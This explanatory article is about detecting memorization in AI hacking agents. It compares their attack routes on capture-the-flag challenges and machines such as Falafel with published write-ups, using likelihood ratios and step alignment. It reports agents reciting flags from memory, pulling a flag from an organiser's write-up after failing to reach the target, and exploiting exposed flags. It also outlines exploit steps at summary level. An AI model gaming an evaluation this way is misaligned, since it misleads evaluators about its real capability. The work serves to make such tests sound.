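# Comparing AI agents' intrusion routes with published solutions to detect memorization

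## Hacking exercises, published solutions and the ways an agent can reach a flag

Comparing intrusion routes with published solutions is a way to judge whether an AI agent worked out how to break into a test system or already had the answer. These agents are programs built around a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose the next command. Model developers and government institutes measure how well agents hack by giving them exercises written for people, many of which have solutions online. An agent that takes the same steps as a published solution gets the same score whether it found them by studying the target, remembered them from its training data or looked them up during the test.

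### Challenges, machines and flags

The usual exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF. Its author builds a deliberate weakness into a program, website or file and hides a secret string, the flag, behind it. A player who exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it for points. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces the contests to the DEFCON hacker conference in 1993. In some contests, teams attack one another's systems while defending their own. Jeopardy-style contests, the source of the test sets discussed here, offer a list of separate puzzles in cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code) and a few other categories. For example, one forensics puzzle from 2023 gives players a file of seemingly random numbers that someone has said is a QR code.

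A vulnerable practice machine is a bigger exercise, consisting of a complete computer image that usually runs several network services. The player starts outside with no account and gains control in stages. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for a system's weaknesses), names VulnHub and Hack The Box as typical platforms. It describes a CTF challenge as a test of depth in one technique, whereas a machine requires a connected attack from first reconnaissance to takeover. A machine can also have more than one way in, which makes comparing routes more informative than it is for a puzzle with a single trick.

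An agent attempts either kind of exercise in a loop. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), the model receives a task description and writes a response containing a command. The surrounding software runs the command on a Linux system and adds the output to the agent's memory, which also holds its last few responses. The cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns.

The worked example is a website that asks for one-time passwords at login. The agent gets a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is only on the server. One file in the source contains a username and password. Another checks the one-time codes with a comparison so loose that a value of the wrong type passes as correct. A solver logs in with the exposed credentials, sends such a value in place of the code and reads the flag.

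A route is the ordered series of steps, described as techniques and targets, by which an agent reaches the flag or takes over a machine. Two agents that type different commands with the same effect have taken the same route. The intended route is the one the challenge's author designed, and a documented route is one that appears in at least one published solution. The two are often the same, but players sometimes publish a solution that the author never thought of.

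None of this affects the score. The evaluator in *Cybench* gives 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else. This is practical because a program can check a flag automatically, as Shao and colleagues point out. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *Reveree* that the check is unambiguous and needs no human grader, but they also hold that a solve rate cannot distinguish reasoning from recall. An optional mode in *Cybench* shows where an agent gets stuck by asking intermediate questions, such as which file contains the credentials. However, those questions also have fixed answers, which an agent could remember just as it could remember the flag.

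### Where the published solutions come from

A write-up is a published account of how someone solved a challenge or a machine. Teams have good reason to keep their solutions secret during a contest but little reason once it ends. The security firm Synacktiv came second in a Hack The Box contest held from 23 to 25 July 2021, and its team published its solutions on 2 August (André, Amic and colleagues, 2021, *HTB Business CTF Write-ups*). Teams have many challenges to write about. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) counted 192 online competitions between January and August 2025 on CTFtime, a site that tracks them. The five they entered had between 16 and 55 problems each.

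Practice machines have no closing date, so the platform retires them. According to Hack The Box, players no longer earn points for a retired machine, which comes with an official write-up and others from users. *Hack The Box Write-ups*, a personal collection, covers only retired content, citing the platform's guidelines and terms of service. A machine's retirement date is therefore a rough earliest date for public solutions, although a player could post one sooner.

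AI models can learn a lot from write-ups, which Peng and colleagues describe as complete records of an attack, with the tactical ideas as well as the technical steps. Some designers of hacking agents load write-ups into a database that the agent consults as it works, so the agent can find a documented route without searching the web.

The best-known test sets draw on this material. NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from New York University's CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023. Shao and colleagues picked them from a pool of 568 after checking that each still worked. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from the practice platform picoCTF. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places picoCTF at high-school level. *Cybench* has 40 tasks from four competitions: Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse 2024, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert.

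To reduce the risk of memorization, Zhang and colleagues chose only contests from 2022 to 2024. Nearly half their tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the eight models they tested. But newer models may have seen every task, and many of the tasks now have write-ups online.

### Six explanations for one flag

A correct flag at the end of a run has at least six possible explanations. They differ in what the agent did and in where the flag first appears in the trace, which is the full record of the agent's actions, the responses it received and, where available, its written reasoning.

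| Explanation | What the agent does | Where the flag first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Works out the weakness from the target and exploits it | In the target's output, or in a calculation from the files |
| Recall of the route | Carries out steps it remembers from training data | In the target's output, or in a calculation from the files |
| Recall of the flag | Produces the string from memory | In the agent's own reasoning or its submission |
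| Lookup | Finds a published solution or flag during the run | On a web page or in a download; in the target's output if the agent took only the route |
| Exposure | Reads a flag that the environment reveals without the intended attack | In a file or an output |
| Guessing | Puts together a plausible string | In the agent's own reasoning or its submission |

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sorts runs along similar lines and describes two that flag matching would count as ordinary successes. In one, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download a program it needed because the network address did not resolve. Without ever having the file, it remarked that the challenge was "well-known" and stated the correct flag. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack, went to the contest organisers' public code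 repository and found a write-up containing the flag. The write-up also described the intended route, but the agent carried out none of it.

Lee and colleagues note that human players normally search for techniques and similar cases before they start. Here, a search counts as lookup only when it turns up a solution or flag for the challenge being attempted.

Exposure can result from a simple mistake. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in November 2025 that agents had found a *Cybench* flag in a configuration file where it should not have been. Milner and colleagues attributed 151 flags to exposure and 17 to recall of the flag or lookup. Guessing rarely works. CAISI saw agents often try to guess *Cybench* flags by combining words and hints from the task description, but they never succeeded.

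Recalling a flag and recalling a route leave different evidence. An agent that recalls a flag can skip the attack, so the flag appears before anything from the target could have supplied it, and there may be no route to compare with a write-up. An agent that recalls a route still attacks the target step by step and gets the flag from it, so its trace can look just like that of a competent solver who had never heard of the challenge. Milner and colleagues' scheme, which checks whether an observed attack came before the flag, would count such a run as a genuine solve. Comparing routes might add something here, though it is also the hardest case. An agent may also combine recall with reasoning, for example by remembering which file holds the weakness and working out the rest.

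To test recall of the flag on its own, Benkraouda and colleagues gave models the description of a challenge, without the program or any tools, and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, which would be two flags if the pool held 27 challenges, as the percentages suggest. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each got at least four consecutive characters right in 25.9% of cases, though GPT-5 had no exact matches. Some of these partial matches could be good guesses, because four characters is a short match and many flags consist of words that hint at the solution. On challenges from NYU CTF Bench, no model produced an exact flag, and partial matches reached at most 3.3%.

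That last result shows that the models could not recite the flags for the NYU challenges, but it leaves open how much they remembered about the solutions. A flag is useful only if every character is right, but an agent that remembers only part of a route can still go to the right file or try the right trick, then find the rest by trial and error.

### What "contamination" covers

The literature has no standard terms for these cases. Lee and colleagues reserve "data contamination" for test material that a model memorized in training, and call it "cheating" when an agent retrieves an existing solution during the run. CAISI uses "solution contamination" for runs in which an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have and would not have in a realistic setting, which covers both lookup and exposure. CAISI treats contamination of the training data as a separate matter, because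 an agent can look up the answer to a challenge that is newer than the model.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination. Four reach the model through training. The fifth, which they call acquired, happens during the run, when the agent finds the answer in its environment, on the web or by breaking out of the test's isolation. They observe that earlier surveys usually count only overlap between the training data and the test as contamination.

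Here, training contamination means only that the challenge, its write-up or its flag was in a model's training data. The term does not cover lookup or exposure. It also does not imply recall, which happens in a particular run, because a model trained on a write-up may still solve the challenge by analysis.

### Why the difference matters

Angulo and colleagues compare the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key. Evaluators want to know what a hacking agent could do to a system that nobody has written up, and an agent's success gives little evidence of that if it recalled a published solution. When many successes on a test come from recall, the test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

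Lee and colleagues hint at the size of the effect. Agents solved 14.4% of the problems in NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% of those in live contests, which had no write-ups yet. The gap cannot all be attributed to memorization, because the live problems were different and may have been harder. Benkraouda and colleagues raise this objection to comparisons between old and new challenges in general.

Memory is also useful in real attacks. Real networks run software with published vulnerabilities, and an agent that remembers how to exploit one can do real damage. Angulo and colleagues account for this by counting prior access as contamination only when it lets the system succeed by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. Remembering the trick behind an invented puzzle helps only with that puzzle, while remembering an attack on a widely used web server is a good part of what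 a real intruder would need.

Some evaluators avoid the question of memorization by leaving out well-documented exercises. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built CHECKMATE, an agent that pairs a language model with a conventional planning program. They excluded Hack The Box and similar challenges from its test, partly because these rely on puzzle-like tricks and partly because their extensive write-ups were likely to be in the training data. They instead tested it on 120 randomly chosen environments from Vulhub, a public collection of containers with known vulnerabilities, and disguised the images so that an agent could not recognise their source.

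The substitution removed the walkthroughs, but a model could still rely on recall. Vulhub reproduces historical flaws in real software, and these have been written about publicly. Peng and colleagues caution that hiding a name does not erase a model's memory of how to exploit the flaw behind it. Another drawback is that each container holds a single vulnerable application. Wang and colleagues concede that this may leave no path to the later stages of an intrusion, such as gaining administrator rights or moving on to another machine.

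## What a match with a write-up can and cannot show

An agent that remembers a published route will usually follow it. An agent that has never seen the write-up may take the same route anyway, because it is the easiest way in or the only one. A match is evidence of recall only to the extent that recall makes the match more likely. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

posterior odds of recall = prior odds of recall × P(route | recall) / P(route | no recall)

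The prior odds are the odds of recall before anyone has looked at the route. P(route | recall) is the probability that an agent takes this route if it is working from memory of the published one. P(route | no recall), the baseline, is the probability that it takes the route otherwise. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of recall, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If an evaluator starts at even odds and the ratio is 3, the odds of recall become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

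Research on membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data, provides a precedent. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) built a test on the likelihood ratio. They argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many training items they catch while wrongly flagging at most about one in a thousand other items. A test can have decent average accuracy and still never identify a single item with confidence. Membership is a different question from recall, but the same reasoning about error rates applies to tests for both.

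A match cannot show whether an agent remembered the write-up from training or looked it up during the task, because it could follow the published route in either case. The calculations below assume that the agent has no web access, so the alternative to remembering the route is working it out.

### Steps that every solver has to take

A match on a forced step has a likelihood ratio of 1, because every successful run must include that step whether or not the agent remembers it. On the *Cybench* login site described earlier, a solver has to get past the one-time code, and the challenge's author planted the loose comparison for that purpose. If there is no other way past the code, every successful run and every write-up will exploit that comparison, so the match is no evidence of where the agent got the idea.

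An early choice can also force the steps after it. Suppose a write-up lists twelve steps. The first is to attack the file server instead of the website, and the other eleven are the only way to proceed from there. A run that follows all twelve has made only one choice that could have gone differently, so it provides only one piece of evidence of memorization. Alignment scores, which measure how much of an expert's write-up an agent completed, count forced steps as well as chosen ones.

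Other steps are optional in principle but so common that they can be treated as forced. Milner and colleagues labelled the steps in their agents' traces by technique. In the exploitation phase, 40% of the steps were writing and running a script to solve the challenge, and web challenges were the only category where exploitation remained distinctive. In the earlier phase of looking for weaknesses, no technique accounted for more than 18% of the steps. It is therefore almost no evidence of memorization if an agent and a write-up both "wrote an exploit script", but agreement on which weakness to attack could be some evidence.

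### A machine with two routes

A match with a write-up may be weak evidence of memorization even when the agent could have taken another route. Suppose a practice machine has two ways in, route A, which is in a published write-up, and route B, which is not. An agent whose training data did not include the write-up tries A and B equally often, and succeeds in 60% of its attempts by A and 15% of its attempts by B.

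In 1,000 attempts, this agent would try each route 500 times and succeed 300 times by A and 75 times by B. Route A would account for 300 of the 375 successes, or 80%, even though the agent has no preference for it. Its share rises from 50% of attempts to 80% of successes because counting only successes favors the easier route. The same selection effect applies to write-ups, because people publish what worked. The documented route therefore tends to be the one that an agent that had never seen the write-up would also succeed with.

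Assuming a recalling agent uses A in 98% of its successes, the table gives the likelihood ratio for each of several observations and the resulting probability of recall for an evaluator who started at even odds.

| Observation | Probability with recall | Probability without recall | Likelihood ratio | Probability of recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success, by A | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 55% |
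| Ten successes, all by A, with independent runs | 82% | 11% | 7.6 | 88% |
| Ten successes, all by A, where each unexposed model has a fixed preference | 82% | 80% | 1.02 | 51% |
| One success, by B | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% |

One match barely changes the estimate. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the baseline, so even an agent certain to use A would produce a ratio of only 1.25. An evaluator who overlooked the selection effect and took 50% as the baseline would assign each match a ratio of about 2. Over ten independent runs, this error compounds to give a ratio above 800 instead of 7.6.

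Whether ten matches are stronger evidence than one depends on what varies between runs. If an unexposed agent effectively chooses its route independently each time, ten successes in a row by A are unusual and the evidence accumulates. But a model may habitually use the same route. Suppose that 80% of unexposed models always choose A and the other 20% always choose B. Across all models, A still accounts for 80% of successes, but ten runs of one model reveal little more than its habit. The ratio drops to 1.02, below that of a single match, because a recalling agent could deviate from A in any of the ten runs, while an unexposed model with a habit of using A never would. If recalling agents were equally consistent, the ratio would stay at 1.2 regardless of the number of runs.

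Real agents seem to have habits. Milner and colleagues cite CyBiasBench, a study of 630 sessions in which five agents attacked three targets under four kinds of prompt. Each agent concentrated on a few of the ten families of attack, whatever the prompt. This is a problem for methods that treat repetition as a sign of memorization, since habit could also cause it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), for instance, assume in *Generalization or Memorization* that a capable model will give varied outputs unless it has memorized the answer.

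*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for membership tests. If half of the models never trained on a certain text would still predict it suspiciously well, though they predict other unseen texts poorly, a test that flags well-predicted texts has a false alarm rate of one half on that text. An investigator who has one model and checks the test on other unseen texts will estimate that rate as zero. More runs of the same agent have the same limitation, since they don't show how other unexposed models would behave, only how consistent this one is.

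A success by route B is much stronger evidence than a match, with a ratio of 10 against recall. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that recalling agents almost never depart from the published route. If they used B in 10% of their successes, the ratio would be only 2. The figure also depends on B being unpublished, which is hard to establish.

Failed attempts contain information that the selection effect hides. In the example, the unexposed agent fails 625 times in 1,000, and 425 of those failures are on route B. A recalling agent would rarely fail on B. If it tried A first 98% of the time, recording the first route tried in every run, successful or not, would give a ratio of about 2 per independent run instead of 1.2.

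### Details that the challenge did not require

Unforced details are better evidence because an agent is unlikely to hit on them by chance. If an unexposed agent would produce a detail 1% of the time and a recalling agent 30% of the time, the detail has a likelihood ratio of 30. Seeing it once would raise an evaluator's suspicion of recall from 10% to 77%. The evidence is strong even though a recalling agent usually omits the detail, because an unexposed agent rarely produces it. The detail's absence is only slight evidence against recall, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.99, or about 0.7.

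Four kinds of detail are worth looking for, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Detail | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A value used before the agent could have discovered it | Logging in with a password from a file the agent has not opened | The password is a common default or follows a guessable pattern |
| Reconnaissance skipped without a reason | Going straight to one obscure page among hundreds | The task description points there, or the challenge is too easy to need a search |
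| A write-up's error repeated | Repeating a pointless step that its author took by mistake | The target misleads everyone in the same way |
| An arbitrary name reproduced | Creating an account with the same odd username as the author | The name comes from a widely used tool or script |

AI developers already look for such details in programming tests. SWE-bench is a set of tasks in which a model repairs real bugs in open-source software, and the human programmers' repairs are public. In the 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using another Claude model to compare each repair with the human one and estimate the probability of memorization. The comparing model gives weight to code that matches word for word where other approaches exist, and to distinctive comments. It is instructed to discount overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway, which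 amounts to ignoring forced steps.

Even a detail that strongly suggests recall may not show whether the agent needed its memory. In one case that Anthropic reports, the model derived, built and tested its own repair, and only then seemed to remember the original and reproduced its exact helper functions. The final code is good evidence of recall, but an evaluator who compared only that code with the published answer would miss that the model already had a solution.

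OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a value that appeared too early. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the name and estimated that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, and the correct version was 4.1. A model working only from the task description would have been unlikely to produce that name.

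OpenAI also had a model question other models about the tasks for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a change. These answers are strong evidence of training contamination. But the models were asked to recite, so the answers do not establish that the models use the same memories when solving a task.

The main difficulty is estimating how likely an agent would be to produce a detail without the write-up. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), for example, an agent attacking a practice network included passwords such as "Winter2022" in its list of guesses. The agent had information that the network's directory dated from 2022, and a season followed by a year is a common weak password. In a trace without that context, a correct guess of this kind could be mistaken for recall.

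The same network has users named after characters from *Game of Thrones*. The agent read a message that mentioned Arya and Jon but failed to add "Needle" to its password list. If it had, an evaluator might have suspected that it had memorized a write-up, but anyone who knows the story could have guessed the password, because Needle is Arya's sword. A language model has read a great deal, and that other knowledge can make a password like this easier to guess.

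Skipped reconnaissance is especially easy to overinterpret. Benkraouda and colleagues recorded which stages of analysis their agents completed. Only 6% of successful picoCTF runs used a disassembler or decompiler, compared with 36% of failed runs, so the successful agents seem to have gone straight to the answer. The researchers note that this is consistent with the models' ability to recite some picoCTF flags, but they also suggest a simpler reason, that most of these challenges are easy and do not need a full analysis. On the harder NYU challenges, 64% of successful runs included disassembly or decompilation. A shortcut suggests memorization only if an agent that had not seen the write-up would have had no reason to take it.

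An evaluator who checks enough details can also find a match by chance. A long write-up might contain 100 incidental details, each with a 1% chance of turning up in an unexposed agent's run. If they are independent, the chance that at least one turns up is 63%. Evaluators can guard against this by listing the telling details and estimating their baselines before reading the trace. Multiplying likelihood ratios can also overstate the evidence if the details aren't independent. Two independent details with a ratio of 30 each give a combined ratio of 900. But an account name and a port number may both come from the same popular script, and an agent that uses it will reproduce both without having seen the write-up.

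### Where a baseline can come from

Every ratio so far has depended on an invented baseline. Zhang, Das and colleagues define what a real one would require for membership tests. They imagine a developer who has collected a training set containing the item in question and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it. The baseline is how a model behaves when trained on everything except that item. Outsiders cannot measure this for a large commercial model because they do not know the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining would cost too much even if they did. Anyone comparing routes therefore needs a substitute, and there are three obvious ones.

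The easiest solvers to find who had no write-up are people in live contests, whose own write-ups describe work they did before any solution was public. If a dozen teams broke in independently through the same weakness, that step was probably forced or close to it, but if they split between several routes, there was a real choice. However, published solutions leave out teams that failed or did not publish a write-up. People also have different habits from language models. A route that only one team in five took might be the first thing a particular model tries, so human frequencies are much better for identifying forced steps than for predicting an agent's preferences.

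Models trained before the write-up was published make a closer comparison. An evaluator can run one on the same machine and see which route it takes. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a related precaution in tests of PentestGPT, an early tool that used language models for penetration testing. The testers included machines released after 2021, which were therefore outside the training data of the OpenAI models they used. They also asked the models whether they knew the machines, but this check is weak, since a model might remember an attack without connecting it to the machine's name.

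Older models are usually less capable, which alone can change the baseline. Suppose an older model tries the two routes of the invented machine equally often, but succeeds in 20% of its attempts by A and 1% of its attempts by B. Route A then accounts for 95% of its successes, compared with 80% for the stronger unexposed agent. An evaluator who used the older model as the baseline would conclude that a success by B counts against recall by a factor of about 2.4, when the correct factor is 10.

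Training cutoffs are also inexact. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets may include material from after the official cutoff. A developer may also have last copied a particular website long before the cutoff, so the training set would lack any write-up published there after that copy but before the cutoff.

The third substitute is a newly built equivalent, a machine with the same kinds of weakness that nobody has written about. The evaluator can use it to test the suspected model itself, but it is hard to decide how similar the new machine should be. If it is too close to the original, a model that remembers the original's route can apply it again, and the baseline then includes the recall it was meant to exclude. If it is too different, a given route may be easier or harder to find than on the original. Zhang and colleagues have the same worry about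 comparing news articles from before and after a cutoff, because the later ones cover different events and may differ in style. A model could treat the two sets differently without having seen either.

Their own remedy is to create a detail whose baseline is known in advance. A publisher picks a random string, such as a nine-digit number, from a large set of equally likely alternatives and adds it to an article. An investigator later checks how highly the model ranks the real string among the alternatives. If the model never saw the string, the chance that it ranks in the top *k* is at most *k* divided by the number of alternatives.

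A write-up's author could use this idea by choosing an account name at random from a list of 1,000. If an agent that had never seen the write-up created an account, it would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of using that name. The name must not help the attack or spread into other public material. The author would also have to choose it before publishing, so the method doesn't work for write-ups already online.

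### Expertise and memory of the target

Recalling a general technique is part of expertise, unlike recalling details of a particular target, such as which file on the site contains the password. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the knowledge would still help on another system with the same weakness but different names, files and passwords.

The right baseline is an agent that has all the relevant expertise and lacks only knowledge of this target. Suppose a challenge depends on an obscure trick that a novice would find 5% of the time and an expert 90% of the time, and an agent recalling the write-up uses it in 98% of runs. The likelihood ratio in favour of recall is then nearly 20 if the baseline is the novice, but only about 1.1 if it is the expert. An evaluator who uses a weak baseline will mistake skill for memory of the write-up.

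Memorization is harder to distinguish from general knowledge when a machine's author builds it around a published vulnerability. Angulo and colleagues distinguish training data that contains a test item from training data that contains the item's source material, and they name cybersecurity among the fields where the second kind of overlap is endemic. A model might never have seen the write-up but know the security advisory, which describes the same attack. Similarly, in OpenAI's "edit_only" example, the model cited in its reasoning the software's release notes, which describe the change for ordinary users. A programmer who had read them would also have known the name.

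Practice on similar targets makes memorization even harder to tell from reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen 3 school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern, which the guide likens to muscle memory. Challenge authors reuse ideas, so a model trained on hundreds of write-ups may also complete a familiar pattern on a machine that is new to it. A better membership test might not settle which machines the model had seen. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag unseen items that resemble a training item. The tests could identify a family of similar items that a model had memorized, but not reliably which of those items it had trained on.

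Publication can turn knowledge of one target into general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the web without any excerpts from the Harry Potter books. It would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than an equally ordinary name, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles repeat it. A well-known practice machine can have a similar effect on a smaller scale when people discuss its trick in tutorials and build it into new challenges. An evaluator who imagines removing only the write-up from the training data will count what the model learned from these tutorials and challenges as expertise. If the evaluator imagines removing them too, the same knowledge counts as recall, and the likelihood ratio for the same run is higher.

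## Comparing a single run with an expert's write-up

An evaluator needs a consistent way to decide which steps match before judging how strongly a match suggests memorization. This takes some work because a write-up is usually a short account of what succeeded, while a trace also contains repeated commands, dead ends and mistakes.

### From commands to matched steps

The evaluator starts by turning the run and the write-up into ordered lists of steps. One workable rule is to count an action as a step only if it changed what the solver knew or could do, so ten versions of the same scan become one step. Failed approaches need their own rule because most write-ups leave them out. The evaluator can list them as extra steps or compare only the steps that worked.

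Each step then gets a label with its technique and target but not the tool, such as "read a password from a configuration file, database account".

The next task is to align the two lists. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of labels that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the write-up goes A, B, C, D and the trace goes A, C, X, B, D, the longest common subsequence has three steps, for example A, B, D. A program can find its length by working through longer and longer beginnings of the two lists. If L(i, j) is the length for the first i steps of the write-up and the first j steps of the trace, then:

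L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if step i and step j have the same label

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1) if they do not

L is zero when either list is empty. Edit distance instead measures the difference between the lists, as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. In this example it is also three.

Overlap and order are best reported separately. All four of the write-up's steps appear in the trace, so the overlap is 100%. Only three are in the same order, so the order score is 75%. The trace also has one step, X, that the write-up lacks.

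### Two agents on Falafel

Falafel is a practice machine that Hack The Box rates as hard. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how PentestGPT and their own successor to it, PentestGPT v2, attacked Falafel. Published solutions include 0x4rt3mis's *HackTheBox - Falafel*, López Pérez's *WriteUp*, and the unsigned *Falafel Writeup w/o Metasploit* and *htb walkthrough falafel for oswe practice* (2020).

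The machine runs a website whose login form leaks password hashes, which are scrambled versions of the passwords. The admin's hash looks like a number in scientific notation that equals zero. The site compares hashes loosely, like the *Cybench* login site, so any password whose hash has the same form will pass. The admin account can upload images, and the solver can use an overlong filename to get a program past the filter. The solver then takes over two ordinary accounts, moshe and yossi, and finally root, the account with full control.

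PentestGPT extracted the hashes and tried to crack the admin's. It failed 47 times and never tried the loose comparison. PentestGPT v2 also tried cracking first, but after repeated failures it looked for other ways to log in and then took over the machine.

| Step | Write-ups that include it | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 | Forced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the password hashes through the login form | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
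| Log in as a second, ordinary website user | 3 of 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Log in as admin through the loose comparison | 4 of 4 | No | Yes | Probably |
| Upload a program with an overlong filename | 4 of 4 | No | Yes | Probably |
| Reuse the database password to become moshe | 4 of 4 | No | Yes | Probably |
| Capture the screen to get yossi's password | 4 of 4 | No | Yes | Probably |
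| Read root's files directly from the disk | 4 of 4 | No | Yes | Probably |

These seven steps are the ones that worked for 0x4rt3mis. PentestGPT completed one of them, an overlap of 14%. PentestGPT v2 completed six in the same order, an overlap of 86%. Its run has a cracking attempt in place of the second user's login, so its edit distance from the write-up is 1. These figures come from a summary of the runs, which could have left out a step such as the second login.

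Repeated attempts can distort edit distance. PentestGPT's distance from the write-up is 6 if its 47 cracking attempts count as one step, but 47 if each counts separately. The overlap is 14% either way.

Most of the steps PentestGPT v2 shares with the write-ups were probably forced. 0x4rt3mis could not crack the admin's hash, and every write-up gets past the login through the loose comparison. *Falafel Writeup w/o Metasploit* describes another published flaw that might have bypassed the upload filter, but reports that it does not work on this machine. None of the write-ups offers a different path through the later accounts.

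Extracting the hashes is not strictly forced. 0x4rt3mis wrote a script that logs in as admin without them, but only because 0x4rt3mis already knew what to enter. For anyone else, the odd-looking hash is the natural clue to the trick. Setting aside the steps that were probably forced leaves only one matching step in PentestGPT v2's 86% overlap, and an agent that had never seen a write-up would have a good reason to take it.

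Four write-ups that agree are weaker evidence that a step is forced than four independent solutions would be, because some of the agreement comes from copying. *htb walkthrough falafel for oswe practice* reports knowing before starting that the machine involved this trick, consulting walkthroughs when stuck, and following one dated June 2018 for the last stage.

### Labels and the choice of write-up

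The score also depends on how much detail the labels contain. The table compares both agents with 0x4rt3mis at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, the four stages are attacking the login system, running code on the server, taking over another user's account and becoming root. Consecutive steps within a stage count as one.

| What the labels contain | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
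| Stage of the attack | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Technique and target | 1 of 7 (14%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Technique, target, and the exact password and filename | 1 of 7 (14%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The broad labels hide the difference between cracking a hash, which failed, and bypassing the comparison, which succeeded. The narrow labels separate solutions that work the same way. For example, Deng and colleagues give a nine-digit password and a filename made of one repeated letter, while 0x4rt3mis used a seven-letter password and a generated pattern. The bottom row assumes that PentestGPT v2 used the password and filename in Deng and colleagues' description of the machine's solution, but they do not present that description as a copy of the commands the agent ran.

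With the same narrow labels, the overlap with *htb walkthrough falafel for oswe practice* is 100%. That write-up skips the second user's login and uses the same nine-digit number and the same kind of filename as the run. These matches are weaker evidence of memorization than they look. Two of the four write-ups use the number as the password and the other two use a seven-letter string, and both are on public lists of strings whose hashes have the right form. If unexposed solvers split the same way, the number's likelihood ratio in favor of memorization could be at most 2. The server's limit explains the length of the filename, and repeating a letter is an obvious way to reach that length.

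Labeling steps by technique and target is a reasonable way to measure how closely the routes agree. An evaluator looking for memorization should separately record matching details that the task didn't require, because they have little effect on an overall score. In a 50-step comparison, copying an odd account name from the write-up changes the overlap by at most two percentage points, but the name could be better evidence of recall than the other 49 steps combined.

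When there are several write-ups, the evaluator can compare the run with each one and report the best match. Pooling all their steps would be misleading, because a run that combined half of one route with half of another would score as a complete match, even though nobody had published that route. A single write-up can also contain alternatives, which should count as separate branches. For example, López Pérez gives two ways to finish Falafel, reading the final file straight from the disk or taking root's login key.

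Adding write-ups can raise the best score but never lower it, even for an agent that has seen none of them. The evaluator therefore needs to compare any baseline runs with the same set of write-ups in the same way.

### CTFJudge

Sorting steps by hand is slow. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) describes CTFJudge, a system that uses a language model instead. One model call turns an expert's write-up into numbered steps with their main actions and commands. Another summarizes the agent's trace in a similar form. A third compares the two summaries and scores the agent on six criteria: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of reconnaissance, exploitation method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability.

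The scores are combined into the CTF Competency Index:

CCI(T, G) = w₁F₁(T, G) + w₂F₂(T, G) + … + w₆F₆(T, G), where w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆ = 1

T is the summary of the trace, G is the summary of the write-up, each F is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. Shao and colleagues give every criterion a weight of one sixth, so the index is a simple average. It runs from 0 to 1, though they report some results out of 100.

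This comparison is looser than a step alignment. An index of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the steps matched, because an agent can do well on efficiency and adaptability without following the expert's route.

Shao and colleagues ran seven models on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench with one write-up each, and scored the runs with CTFJudge. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most challenges, 38, and scored between 77.5 and 84.5 out of 100 across the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, but Pro had the higher average index. Successful and failed runs had similar scores for reconnaissance and understanding, and differed mainly in exploitation, efficiency and adaptability.

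One of the three runs described in detail is on "slithery", where the agent has to escape from a restricted Python program that blocks a list of words. The expert read the program's code, noticed that an encoding tool was still available and used it to disguise the blocked commands. Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, tested how the program behaved and planned the same kind of bypass. It scored 1.0 on all six criteria, even though it took two stages and the expert took four.

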